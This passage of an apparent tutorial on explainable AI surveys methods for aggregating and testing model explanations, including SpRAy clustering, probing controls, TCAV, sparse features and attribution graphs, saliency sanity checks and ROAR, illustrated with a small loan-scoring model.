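1. Explain many cases, and put the results in a table *W* with a row for each case and a column for each feature.
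2. Give each feature *j* an importance, *Iⱼ* = √(Σ*ᵢ* |*Wᵢⱼ*|).
3. Define the coverage of a set of cases as the sum of *Iⱼ* over every feature that has a non-zero weight in at least one of them.
4. Add the case that raises coverage most, and repeat until the set is as large as the reader has time for.

"Submodular" means that the coverage a case adds never increases as the set grows. Because of this, adding whichever case increases coverage most at each step always reaches at least 63% of the best possible coverage.

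On the loan model, the linear fit around any applicant gives all three features a non-zero weight, so the method's first pick covers all three and a second adds nothing. If that pick is our applicant, the reader will see that a long loan lowers the score and may assume that it does so for everyone. One remedy is to cover each feature's positive and negative weights separately. Our applicant and an employed applicant who wants a short loan would then be enough, because loan length and employment each have opposite signs in the two explanations.

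### Clustering heat maps

Another way to summarise explanations is to group similar ones. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) did this for image classifiers in *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn*. Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was watching its trainer's reactions. A model has the same fault when it gets the right answer from an accidental clue.

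They compared two classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a set of 9,963 photographs labelled with 20 kinds of object. One was a neural network already trained on a much larger collection. The other was a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that summarises small patterns in a photograph and passes the summary to a linear model. Average precision measures how well a model ranks photographs that contain an object above those that don't. Over all 20 kinds of object, the network averaged 72.1% and the older model 60.0%. On horses, the two models were almost level, at 81.6% and 80.5%.

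LRP heat maps showed that the network relied on the horse and rider, while the older model often relied on the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse photographs had a copyright tag from their source website. People had used the dataset as a benchmark for years without noticing the tags.

A person had found the tag by looking through heat maps one at a time. Lapuschkin and colleagues wanted a faster way, and proposed *spectral relevance analysis*, or SpRAy. A program computes a heat map for every photograph in a class, shrinks the maps to the same small size (20 by 20 in this study), and links each map to the ones most like it. It records the links in a matrix *W*, with 1 for a link and 0 otherwise. If *D* is a diagonal matrix with the number of links for each map, the program then computes the eigenvalues of

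*L* = *D* − *W*

The number of zero eigenvalues equals the number of completely separate groups. Real groups usually overlap a little, so the program looks for a few eigenvalues close to zero followed by a jump. A person then inspects the groups.

The method also works on the loan model, where linking each applicant to the one with the most similar SHAP values gives four pairs with identical values. Four eigenvalues are 0 and four are 2, so the jump comes after the fourth. The pairs correspond to the four possible scores, and our applicant's partner is the employed applicant with a low income who wants a short loan. Like averages, clusters depend on the local method, and clustering the gradients instead would pair applicants who differ only in income.

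SpRAy found four groups among the older model's heat maps for horse photographs. In one, the model relied on a horse and rider, and in another, on hurdles and other parts of a riding competition. In the remaining two, it relied on the tag, with upright photographs in one group and wide ones in the other. The network's heat maps formed a single group, and so did the photographs themselves. A tag covers so few pixels that comparing the photographs wouldn't reveal it, but it stands out in a map of what the model used.

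A cluster still needs interpretation. *A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine* (Rizzo, Veneri and colleagues, 2022) separates the evidence taken from a model from the meaning people give it, and treats the meaning as a hypothesis to test. Lapuschkin and colleagues tested their interpretation by editing the tag out of a horse photograph. The older model no longer recognised the horse, while the network's output hardly changed. When they added the tag to a picture of a sports car, the older model detected a horse. Across the test photographs, it also found a much larger share of the horses in tagged pictures than in untagged ones.

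The tag shows that SpRAy can recover a known fault, but better evidence of its usefulness is that it found a fault people had missed when they inspected heat maps from all 20 classes. The network needed square inputs, so a program had padded the photographs by repeating their edge pixels. Aeroplane photographs often have clear sky at the edge, so the padding produced plain blue borders. SpRAy found a group of aeroplane photographs in which the network relied on these borders. Padding the photographs in other ways lowered the average aeroplane score, and random noise lowered it most. The borders therefore affected the network's output, although it didn't depend mainly on them.

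SpRAy groups the maps automatically, but a person has to recognise that one group is about a copyright tag. Lapuschkin and colleagues therefore overstate the automation when they write that SpRAy summarises a classifier's strategies "without any human interaction". Their term elsewhere, "semi-automated", describes it better.

Later work made this inspection easier. Spectral clustering first computes a set of coordinates for each heat map, and the original method didn't use them. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) feeds these coordinates to programs that draw a two-dimensional map, so a person can see the groups in a large dataset. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) tested SpRAy with a planted clue by making half of the handwritten zeros red and all the remaining digits white. The heat maps for the zeros fell into two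 clear groups, one based on colour and the other on shape. This is a useful check with a known answer, though an easy one. The study also points out that Lapuschkin and colleagues never explained why they chose spectral clustering over other clustering methods.

### Why pixels and word positions can't simply be averaged

Averaging works for the loan model because every form has the same entries in the same places. Photographs aren't aligned this way, so the middle pixel may show a ship's sail in one and a ship's bow in another. Lapuschkin and colleagues averaged the network's heat maps for ships and found that the most important region was the centre of the image. That reflects where photographers put ships and doesn't show which parts of a ship the network uses.

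The average can still reveal a clue that stays in one place. For the older model, the average horse map was brightest along the bottom and in the lower left corner, where the tags were. But a clue that moves around will blur into the background. SpRAy has the same weakness, to a lesser degree, because it compares maps cell by cell. This is probably why it put the tag in two groups, since the tag ends up in a different place when a wide photograph is shrunk than when an upright one is.

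Text has the same problem. The third word might be "not" in one film review and "actor" in another, so an average attribution for position three means little. Averaging by word is better, but it can hide interactions. If "good" raises the score in some reviews and lowers it after "not" in others, its signed mean could be zero, as with loan length.

One solution is to convert each map into quantities that mean the same thing for every input before averaging. The photographs in PASCAL VOC come with boxes drawn around the objects. For each photograph, Lapuschkin and colleagues took the pixels with positive relevance and divided their average relevance outside the box by their average relevance inside it. A high ratio means that the model relies heavily on the surroundings, wherever the object is. The network's ratios were lower than the older model's in most classes. The exceptions included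 chairs, sofas and dining tables, which often appear in each other's surroundings.

They did a similar analysis of a network that learned to play Breakout, a video game in which the player knocks out bricks with a ball. For every frame, they compared the average relevance of the ball, the paddle and the tunnel through the bricks with the average for the whole screen. The tunnel's relevance rose late in training, as the network learned to send the ball behind the wall. When they repeated the analysis with gradients instead of LRP, the tunnel got no weight, so the results didn't show this change of strategy. Averaging by object solved the problem of position, but it couldn't recover what the local method missed.

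### Altering images in several ways at once

Another solution is to use changes that apply to any photograph, such as making it darker, instead of pixels. Kharyuk, Matveev and Oseledets (2025), in *Exploring specialization and sensitivity of convolutional neural networks*, fed altered photographs to three trained image classifiers and computed statistics on how the networks responded. Engineers use the same kind of alterations for data augmentation during training, but these networks stayed fixed. The result is an aggregate explanation, because the altered photographs were only a means of getting the statistics.

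They used two sets of alterations. The first included erasing a rectangle, sharpening, shifting the pixels around, removing colour and blurring. The second included changing the brightness, contrast, saturation or hue, flipping or rotating the photograph, and blurring an oval patch. They applied several alterations to the same photograph because conditions in the real world also vary together. Blurring before rotating can give a different picture from rotating before blurring, so they treated the order as another variable.

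Each unit inside a network responds differently to each altered photograph. Kharyuk and colleagues used Sobol indices and Shapley values to divide the variance of these responses among the alterations. They also measured how much of the variance came from the order of the alterations and from the class of object in the photograph. The same method divided the variance of the loan scores among three features, with loan length in place of the change in hue. They chose variables like the change in hue because there are far fewer of them than pixels and because people understand them more easily. Hue also means the same thing in every photograph, unlike a pixel.

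They also measured each network's accuracy with one alteration at a time. The table shows the percentage of photographs for which the top answer was correct.

| Alteration | AlexNet | VGG11 | ResNet18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.3 | 68.9 | 69.7 |
| Horizontal flip | 56.2 | 68.8 | 69.6 |
| Sharpening | 55.9 | 68.6 | 69.4 |
| Erased rectangle | 39.7 | 58.7 | 57.1 |
| Colour removed | 34.0 | 55.0 | 55.9 |
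| Hue changed | 33.9 | 51.6 | 55.3 |

The variance shares agree with the large losses in accuracy, since all three networks responded strongly to changes in hue and to the removal of colour. They also suggest that a network can respond internally to a change that doesn't affect its answer, which accuracy alone can't show. Flipping and sharpening both left accuracy almost unchanged, but flipping produced clear patterns of response inside the networks, while sharpening had little effect in most layers.

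The order of the alterations had a small main effect and a small Shapley value but a large total effect. This pattern suggests that the order interacts with many alterations at once, so each gets only a small share of the interaction effect. Loan length also had a large total effect, with no main effect, but its Shapley share was substantial because it interacts with only one other feature.

These shares depend on how strong the alterations were. Kharyuk and colleagues sharpened every photograph by the same modest amount, and a stronger setting might have given sharpening a larger share. The three networks are also old designs, so newer ones may have different sensitivities. The procedure would still apply to newer networks, as long as users report the range of each alteration along with its share.

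## Statistics about concepts and internal units

Some properties that a network computes internally mean the same thing in every input, as hue does. An image network might respond to stripes wherever they appear, and a language model might respond to any mention of Texas. A program that can locate such a concept inside a model can compute statistics about it over thousands of inputs, even though the same pixel or word position holds different content in each one.

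Each layer of a network outputs a list of numbers, called its *activations*. When the loan model is written as a small network, one layer outputs income *a* and the product *m* = *te*. The score is 50 + 20*a* + 15*m*, so a higher *m* always raises the score, but a longer loan does not always raise it. The formula shows what *m* means here, but a layer of a real network can have thousands of activations, all unlabeled.

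### Probing classifiers

A *probe* is a small classifier that predicts a property from a layer's activations. To probe a language model for parts of speech, a program does the following:

1. Run the model on sentences in which people have labelled each word as a noun, a verb and so on.
2. Record the activations for each word.
3. Train the probe to predict the labels from the activations, leaving the model unchanged.
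4. Measure the probe's accuracy on new sentences.

A probe's accuracy is an aggregate statistic, but it can be high for the wrong reason. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) gives the example of a probe that learns that "walk" is a verb without using information about the word's role in the sentence.

Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a check for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, so that "walk" might count as an adjective wherever it appeared, and trained the same kind of probe on them. A probe can learn these labels only by memorising words. The *selectivity* of a probe is its accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on the random ones.

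The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes the control as assigning random labels to inputs, but omits that each word must keep the same random label every time it occurs. If each occurrence got a new random label, no probe could predict the labels in new sentences, so every probe that was accurate on the real task would look selective.

Hewitt and Liang tested several probes on ELMo, a language model from 2018. The table gives percentages.

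| Probe | ELMo layer | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | First | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Linear | Second | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | First | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Neural network, 10 hidden units | First | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large neural probe is only 0.1 points more accurate than the linear one on the real labels, but it memorises far more, so its accuracy is weaker evidence about ELMo. The two statistics also rank ELMo's layers differently for parts of speech. Accuracy is slightly higher for the first layer but selectivity is higher for the second, perhaps because the identity of a word is easier to read from the first.

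*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption behind selectivity that success on random labels must come from the probe alone. Activations contain the identity of the word, which determines its random label, so a probe that reads activations well may also do well on the random labels. The paper tested a new kind of probe that got 74.5% of the random labels right, only 19.8 points below its accuracy on the real ones. That made it the least selective probe in the comparison, although the paper's other results suggested the opposite.

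A control is most useful when it matches the shortcut a probe might use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict whether patching in an internal state from a model's step-by-step reasoning would succeed. States from early in the reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe could do well from position alone. One control therefore shuffled the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes in the main results scored higher than this control. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the average margin was 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

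### Information the model doesn't use

The main objection to probing is that a model may not use the information a probe finds. If the loan network's layer also passed on the applicant's region, and the next step multiplied region by zero, a probe could predict region perfectly even though region never affected a score.

A probe can even predict a feature that the network never received as input. In the earlier example, everyone with a low income lives in the north, so a probe could predict region from income alone.

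In *Determining the Relevance of Features for Deep Neural Networks*, Reimers, Runge and Denzler built a test case in which they could check which feature a network used. They trained a tiny network to tell pictures of a box from pictures of a cross. Seven small patterns appear in every box and in no cross, so any one of them is enough to tell the two apart. The network had a single filter and could detect only one pattern, which they identified by inspecting the filter. Yet the strength of each of the seven patterns accounted for more than 97.5% of the variance in the output.

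Comparing pictures within each class revealed the right pattern. Random noise made each pattern slightly stronger in some boxes than in others, and the output was related only to the strength of the pattern in the filter. This test needs no access to the network's internals, but the property has to vary among inputs of the same class.

### Concept activation vectors

A probe's accuracy shows whether a layer encodes a concept. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, introduced a method called TCAV to test whether the model's output is also sensitive to it. To test whether "striped" matters to an image network's zebra score:

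1. Collect pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures.
2. Run both sets through the network and record the activations at one layer.
3. Train a linear classifier to separate the two sets. The direction at right angles to its boundary, pointing towards the striped side, is the *concept activation vector*, *v*.
4. For each zebra photograph, compute how fast the zebra score changes as the activations move along *v*.
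5. Report the share of zebra photographs for which the score rises.

If *f*(*x*) is the list of activations for photograph *x*, and *h* is the rest of the network up to the zebra score, the rate of change in step 4 is

*S*(*x*) = ∇*h*(*f*(*x*)) · *v*

This is a gradient like those behind heat maps, but taken with respect to activations instead of pixels. If *S* is positive for 72 of 100 zebra photographs and negative for the other 28, the TCAV score is 72/100, or 0.72.

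Kim and colleagues tested the method in a case where they could estimate the right answer. They printed captions on photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, and trained four networks, each on a version with a different share of wrong captions. They then removed the captions to see how much each network had relied on them. The networks recognised cabs mainly from the picture, but their reliance on the picture for cucumbers varied with the share of wrong captions. The TCAV scores closely followed this pattern.

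TCAV has also been applied to a model that graded diabetic eye disease from 0 to 4. The concept for a type of aneurysm that doctors associate with grade 2 had a relatively high score for grade 1. This is consistent with the model's known fault of often grading mild cases (grade 1) as moderate (grade 2).

### Random directions

Even a random set of pictures gives a direction, so a TCAV score needs a baseline. In the loan network, the gradient with respect to (*a*, *m*) is (20, 15) for every applicant, so moving along a given direction raises either all eight applicants' scores or none of them. Half of all random directions would therefore get a perfect TCAV score of 1.

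Kim and colleagues retrain the concept vector, typically 500 times, with a new batch of random pictures each time. They keep the concept only if a t-test shows that the average score differs from 0.5. In one layer of an image network, "dotted" had a high score for the zebra class but failed this test.

*Explaining Explainability* (Nicolson, Schut et al., 2024) compares concept scores with those of vectors learned from random pictures. Suppose repeated runs for "striped" give scores between 0.68 and 0.76. These scores stand out if random vectors score between 0.4 and 0.6, but if random vectors range from 0.1 to 0.9, a single score of 0.72 would be unremarkable.

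A concept can pass the t-test and still matter very little. With 500 runs and a standard deviation of 0.1, the standard error is about 0.0045, so even an average of 0.52 would be significantly different from 0.5.

### How often and how much

The TCAV score is the fraction of photographs whose score rises, regardless of how much each score changes. Suppose moving along "striped" raises the zebra score at a rate of 0.1 for 72 photographs and lowers it at a rate of 5 for the other 28. The TCAV score is still 0.72, although the average rate is about −1.3. In the loan network, *a* and *m* both get a TCAV score of 1, although their effects are 20 and 15. Kim and colleagues note that a measure could include size.

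A score near 0.5 is also ambiguous. *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025) interprets it as no consistent effect, which is different from no effect. For example, loan length scores 0.5 when the statistic is calculated on the application form itself, even though changing the loan length moves every applicant's score by 30 points.

When a photograph's *S* is close to zero, a slightly different set of striped pictures can flip its sign. Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026), in *α-TCAV*, point out that collecting more examples doesn't help if the true value is zero, because the sign remains a coin toss. They replace each yes-or-no vote with a graded one. In the version they consider most principled, they divide *S* by its standard error and convert the result into the probability that the true value is positive. For example, if *S* is 0.1 with a standard error of 0.2, the photograph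 counts as 0.69 instead of 1.

This makes the score more stable, but it still doesn't measure how much a concept matters. With a hundred times as many examples, the standard error would fall to about 0.02, and the same tiny effect would count as almost exactly 1.

### Directions that mix concepts

Nicolson and colleagues show that a vector labelled "red" can also represent other concepts. They trained networks on artificial pictures of coloured, textured shapes. In one version of the data, only triangles could be red. The class "striped triangles" depended only on stripes and shape, but "red" also got a high TCAV score because its vector had become similar to the vector for "triangle". The network classified all 2,374 test pictures with striped triangles correctly, so Nicolson and colleagues think it probably didn't use red. But the network could have treated red as extra evidence of a triangle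 without making any mistakes, so pictures of striped red squares would be a better test.

TCAV scores can also depend on the layer. In an image network trained on ordinary photographs, Nicolson and colleagues found that a classifier could detect "striped" with over 96% accuracy at every layer they tested. But the TCAV scores suggested that stripes helped the tiger and leopard classes at one late layer and made no difference at earlier ones. They recommend testing several layers, because the vectors at different layers may represent different aspects of the concept.

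### Sparse features in language models

Probes and concept vectors can find only the concepts that somebody thinks to look for. Another approach is to let a program find the concepts first and label them afterwards. Individual neurons are poor candidates, because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. A *sparse autoencoder* instead learns a large dictionary of directions *dᵢ* and rewrites each list of activations *x* as a sum of a few of them:

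*x* ≈ Σ*ᵢ* *cᵢdᵢ*

Most of the strengths *cᵢ* are zero because training penalises using too many directions at once, as well as errors in the reconstruction. Researchers call the directions "features", but they are internal to the model, so *sparse features* is a clearer name here. A *transcoder* is similar, but it imitates what a block of the network does to its input instead of reconstructing the activations. Anthropic trained one with 30 million sparse features for its model Claude 3.5 Haiku.

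A program can explain a sparse feature with a marked input, by highlighting the words in a passage where the feature is active, or with an aggregate statistic, by counting how often the feature is active over a large collection of text. According to *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025), the public website Neuronpedia displays a card for each sparse feature of selected models.

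People usually label a sparse feature by reading the passages where it is most active. Finding those passages requires running the model on a whole collection of text and ranking the passages by the feature's activation, so the label depends on an aggregate calculation as well as on highlighted text.

Suppose a sparse feature is active on 500 words in a collection of a million words, and someone labels it "Texas" because its twenty strongest passages are all about Texas. A count over all 500 words shows that 300 are in passages about Texas and 200 are in passages about other southern states, so the label fits only 60% of the cases. If the collection has 1,200 words in passages about Texas, the feature is active on only a quarter of them, so a passage can be about Texas even when the feature is inactive.

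In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) call their own short labels very rough. This matters for any explanation built from sparse features. *DifFRACT* (2026), which studies image generators, points out that a diagram of such features is useful only if the features correspond to meaningful concepts.

### Attribution graphs

An *attribution graph* traces how sparse features affect each other and the output on one prompt. Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the text "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it answered "Austin". In the graph, features for "Dallas" activated features for "Texas", which combined with features for "capital" to promote "Austin". A more direct route from "Dallas" to "Austin" was also active.

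The companion paper, *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), explains how to build such a graph. A program substitutes a transcoder for some of the model's blocks and holds the attention weights at their values for the prompt. It then adds error terms so that the output matches the original model exactly. The arrow from sparse feature *s* to sparse feature *t* has the value

*A* = *c* × *w*

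where *c* is the strength of *s* on this prompt and *w* is the weight of the connection. In the loan network, the arrow from *m* to the score is −15 for our refused applicant and +15 for an approved one, although the weight is 15 for everyone. The arrow is a local explanation, and the weight is a fact about the model. In a language model, even *w* depends on the prompt, because the attention weights do. Ameisen and colleagues also examined weights that apply across prompts, but interference between the weights often made these harder to interpret than a graph.

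The graphs are large, so a program removes the parts with little influence. The smaller graph typically has a tenth of the nodes and explains 20% less of the behaviour. A person then groups related sparse features by hand.

Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even those graphs captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. They describe their examples as existence proofs and as a biased sample. The Dallas graph is therefore evidence that Haiku can reason in two steps, but it doesn't show how often Haiku does so. They found signs that Haiku plans its rhymes in about half of the poems they examined. In the rest, either the model didn't plan or the transcoder had no sparse feature for the planned word. Haiku dates from 2024, so none of these figures describes today's strongest models.

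### Combining graphs from many prompts

A general claim requires graphs from many prompts. The computation is manageable. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) reports that tracing takes seconds for a model with 0.6 billion parameters and a minute or two for one with 14 billion. Reading and grouping the results takes much longer, and several projects from 2026 try to automate that work.

*ADAG* (2026) traces a set of questions about capitals, sorts the units from all the graphs into 64 clusters, and describes each cluster. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) use a language model to group sparse features by their descriptions. In 97 of 100 questions like the one about Dallas, the method found a group for the intermediate step, such as the state. This is much better evidence of a general pattern than one graph, though it covers only one type of question.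 Patel and colleagues also annotated 1,000 graphs from Wikipedia text and had a language model pick out the interesting ones for people to review. This helps find such cases but doesn't show how common they are.

Combining graphs also raises the question of how to average. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) uses several phrasings of the same fact. Word positions differ between phrasings, so it adds up each sparse feature's scores over all positions in a prompt. It then combines the totals *Φ* from *m* prompts with a power mean:

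((1/*m*) × Σ *Φ^ρ*)^(1/*ρ*)

Suppose one sparse feature scores 1 on each of four phrasings, and another scores 4 on one phrasing and 0 on the rest. Both have an ordinary average of 1. Setting *ρ* = ½ rewards consistency, giving the first feature 1 and the second 0.25. Setting *ρ* = 2 rewards a strong effect on any one phrasing, giving the first 1 and the second 2. The method discards sparse features whose effects change direction between prompts, so it would miss one that behaved like loan length.

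*How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) uses graphs to trace what leads a probe to detect a concept, such as toxicity, in 100 prompts per concept. The graphs differed at the periphery, but the paper concludes that they share a common core, because the sparse features that best predicted the probe's result appeared 6 to 21 times as often as a random one. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a random sparse feature is rarely active. If a random feature appeared in 1% of the graphs, the top ones would appear in only 6% to 21%.

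### Changing the activations

A model may not use the information a probe finds. The best way to test this is to change the activations and see whether the output changes. Lindsey and colleagues did this with the original model, because a graph describes only the version that contains the transcoder. When they suppressed the "Dallas" group, the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed "Texas" and activated "California", it answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the model used the intermediate step on that prompt.

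Some of these checks are less independent of the graph than they seem, because the method holds activations up to a chosen layer at fixed values. This can guarantee that changes to sparse features before that layer agree with the graph, so Lindsey and colleagues give most weight to changes in the model's answer. Some swaps needed a stronger intervention to alter the answer, especially when the replacement for "Texas" wasn't a US state, and a strong enough intervention could create activations that no real prompt produces.

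Intervention can't separate concepts that share a direction, either. In the example where region follows income, a probe for region on the loan network finds the direction of income. Moving our applicant one unit "south" along that direction adds 20 points to the score, although the network doesn't use region. The bank would need a low-income applicant from the south to tell the two apart.

An intervention on one prompt gives only a local result. Finding a group for the intermediate step in 97 of 100 graphs shows how often the step appears. Measuring how often the model relies on it would require suppressing that group on each prompt and counting how many answers change.

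## Checking whether an explanation is true of the model

If a program suppresses a group of sparse features and the answer changes as predicted, the explanation has passed a test against the model itself. Heat maps, attributions and importance charts need tests too, because a false one can look as convincing as a true one. It makes sense to start with tests that need little computation and can rule out a method completely, before those that require retraining.

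### Randomising the model

An explanation of a trained model should change if the model loses everything it has learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, turned this idea into a test:

1. Compute a heat map with the trained network.
2. Replace the weights in the network's top layer with random numbers, and compute the map again.
3. Continue down the network, one layer or block at a time, until no trained weights are left.
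4. Measure how similar each new map is to the original.

They ran the test on Inception v3, a widely used image network, and on smaller networks trained on pictures of digits and clothes. Gradient maps and Grad-CAM maps changed when the weights were randomized, as they should. But maps from *guided backpropagation*, a version of the gradient that discards negative values on the way back through the network, stayed the same even when every weight was random. An edge detector, which uses no model, produces very similar pictures.

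For integrated gradients and gradient times input, the result depended on how the maps were compared. The outline of a bird was still visible after several blocks of Inception were given random weights, and the ranking of pixels by absolute attribution stayed close to the original. When the ranking took signs into account, its correlation with the original fell to zero almost immediately. Both methods multiply gradients by the input or by its difference from a baseline, so the input image shapes the map whatever the weights are.

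The same thing happens in the loan model if we replace the weights 20 and 15 with random numbers, say 4 and −7. Our applicant's gradient changes from (20, −15, +15) to (4, +7, −7), and gradient times input changes from (0, −15, −15) to (0, +7, +7). A bar chart of the absolute values of gradient times input would rank the features the same way for the trained model and an untrained one, with loan length and employment tied for first and income last.

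Adebayo and colleagues also trained new networks on shuffled labels until the networks had memorised over 95% of those labels. These networks did no better than chance on new pictures. Gradient maps again changed substantially. The maps from integrated gradients changed too, but they still showed the digits so clearly that an analyst could have mistaken them for maps of a properly trained network.

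A method's result on these tests depends on the task. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) put several objects in one picture, such as a digit and a shape, and trained separate networks to recognise each. Guided backpropagation then highlighted the object that determined the label, and its maps for the trained networks clearly differed from its maps for a random network, so it passed the modified test. The plain gradient also passed. Passing proves little, however, because a method that coloured pixels according to the last digits of the network's weights would pass too.

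### Shifting the input

Another quick test changes the numbers that represent an input without changing the model's output. Suppose the bank records low income as 1 and high income as 2, instead of 0 and 1, and lowers the constant in its formula from 50 to 30. All eight applicants keep their scores, and the gradient for income is still 20. But gradient times input now gives our applicant's income +20 instead of 0.

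In *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017) compared two networks that read handwritten digits. The first took pixel values from 0 to 1. The second had the same weights but took values from −1 to 0, with the constants in its first layer adjusted to cancel the shift. The two made identical predictions and got 98.3% of the digits right.

Gradients and guided backpropagation gave the same maps for both networks, but gradient times input and layer-wise relevance propagation gave different ones. Integrated gradients gave different maps with a baseline of zero but the same maps with a black image, because the value for black shifts with the data. When Kindermans and colleagues added a checkerboard pattern instead of a constant, integrated gradients failed with the black baseline too. Their results also show that people can manipulate explanations.

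A changed map can still be correct. After the shift, zero stands for the brightest pixel value instead of the darkest, so integrated gradients with a baseline of zero compares the digit with a white picture instead of a black one. The analyst's error is to leave the baseline at zero without noticing that its meaning has changed. A bank can avoid this error by describing its baseline in words, such as "compared with a low income".

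Guided backpropagation passes the shift test although it failed the original weight test, so neither test can replace the other. The shift test also works only for changes that the model is known to ignore. Adjusting constants easily guarantees this, but a real network may well respond to a change such as dimmer lighting.

### Deleting the marked parts

If a heat map marks the pixels a network relies on, deleting them should harm its predictions more than deleting other pixels. The usual test blanks out the highest-scoring pixels and measures the fall in accuracy. As with the grey squares used for occlusion, though, part of the fall may occur because the altered pictures are unlike those the network was trained on.

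Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how large this effect can be. In photographs from ImageNet, a collection of over a million labelled images, they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with the average colour. The accuracy of a network trained on ordinary photographs fell from 76.7% to 0.5%. New networks trained on the altered photographs reached 63.5%, so most of the useful information remained.

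They therefore proposed a test called ROAR, for "remove and retrain":

1. Compute a heat map for every photograph in the training and test sets.
2. Replace the highest-ranked pixels with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training photographs, and measure its accuracy on the altered test photographs.
4. Compare the result with that of a random ranking.

Hooker and colleagues tested 18 methods on three collections of photographs, with five new networks for each setting. The table gives some results for ImageNet with 90% of the pixels removed. Lower accuracy means the ranking found more of the pixels that mattered.

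| Ranking | Accuracy after retraining (%) |
|---|---|
| Random | 63.5 |
| Edge detector | 65.9 |
| Gradient | 66.8 |
| Integrated gradients | 68.2 |
| Guided backpropagation | 70.4 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared, using gradients | 11.1 |
| VarGrad, using gradients | 10.4 |

Three popular methods did worse than random guessing. The two successful methods compute gradients for 15 noisy copies of each photograph. SmoothGrad-Squared averages the squares of these gradients, and VarGrad takes their variance.

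Retraining solves the problem of unfamiliar pictures but creates new problems, because the test no longer examines the original network. As with LOCO, a feature can look unimportant because the new model gets the same information from another feature. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that their test may show no effect until every copy of that information is removed.

*Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) points out that a retrained network can use the positions of the missing pixels as clues. In a smaller test on CIFAR-10, *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) found that smoothing a heat map improved its result. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023), revised for a 2026 workshop, reports a persistent bias towards blurry maps in ROAR and a related test. Hooker and colleagues noticed that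 SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad tended to remove whole objects while the other methods removed scattered pixels, so part of these two methods' large advantage may come from this bias.

Testing without retraining takes less computation but requires choosing a replacement value. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) shows that the ranking of explanation methods under such tests depends heavily on this choice. Deleting our applicant's income, for instance, changes the score by 0 points if the replacement is zero, by 10 if the program averages over both incomes, and by 20 if it substitutes the other income. Comparisons of methods should therefore repeat the test with several replacements.

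A model trained on inputs with missing parts avoids much of this difficulty. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) defines faithfulness to require that attributions predict the effects of a specified set of alterations to within a stated tolerance, and that the model's training has prepared it for those alterations. For instance, if a language model was trained on text with hidden words, one can test an explanation by hiding words. The definition is useful because it requires the tester to name the alterations, but it excludes most models already in use.

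### Planting a known cause

In a planted-cause test, researchers make a model depend on a known clue and check whether the explanation identifies it. Kim and colleagues ran such a test by printing captions on photographs of cabs and cucumbers.

Researchers can also use planted causes to check the tests themselves. Hooker and colleagues generated artificial data with 16 features, only four of which helped to predict the label, and fitted a linear model. They then deleted features in the worst possible order, with the four useful ones last. Accuracy fell quickly when they didn't retrain the model, which made this ranking look good. When they did retrain it, accuracy didn't fall until all 12 useless features were gone. This is strong evidence against deletion without retraining, though a linear model on clean data is an easy case for retraining.

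A model may not use a clue planted in its training data. Suppose the bank adds a code to the approved applications in its data and trains a new model. If the model can predict well enough from loan length and employment, it may not use the code, and an explanation that leaves the code out would be right. Before judging the explanation, the bank has to add the code to some applications, remove it from others, and see whether the scores change.

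*XAI-Units* (2025) avoids this problem by using neural networks whose weights are set by hand instead of learned in training. Researchers therefore know what each network does with each feature, and can test an explanation method on one kind of interaction at a time. The loan model serves the same purpose. But handmade networks are much simpler than the ones people need to explain, so a method could explain all of them correctly and still fail on a large language model.

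When nobody knows the cause in advance, researchers can establish it by intervening on the model. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) computed SHAP attributions for 116 sparse features in a language model and compared them with the effects of changing those features' activations. In the linear part of the study, the correlation between attributed and measured importance was 0.26. The paper calls this moderate, but it is better described as weak. For the direction of the effect, the correlation was −0.05, which is indistinguishable from zero, while the weights of a simple probe reached 0.41. On this evidence, SHAP only weakly indicates which internal features matter and does not indicate which way they push the output.

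### Repeating the explanation

Many explanations involve random numbers or a sample of cases, so it helps to run them again and see what changes. The simplest way is to use the same model and input. If a program estimates the Shapley value of our applicant's loan length from 100 random orders, the standard error is 0.75, so most runs will give a value between −9 and −6.

If the explanation is a statistic, the bank should also draw a new sample of applicants or estimate the sampling error from the sample it has. With 100 applicants, the 95% intervals for permutation importance are about 161 to 239 for income and 362 to 538 for loan length, so another sample is unlikely to change the ranking. With ten applicants, the intervals are roughly 76 to 324 and 171 to 729. These overlap, so another sample could reverse the ranking.

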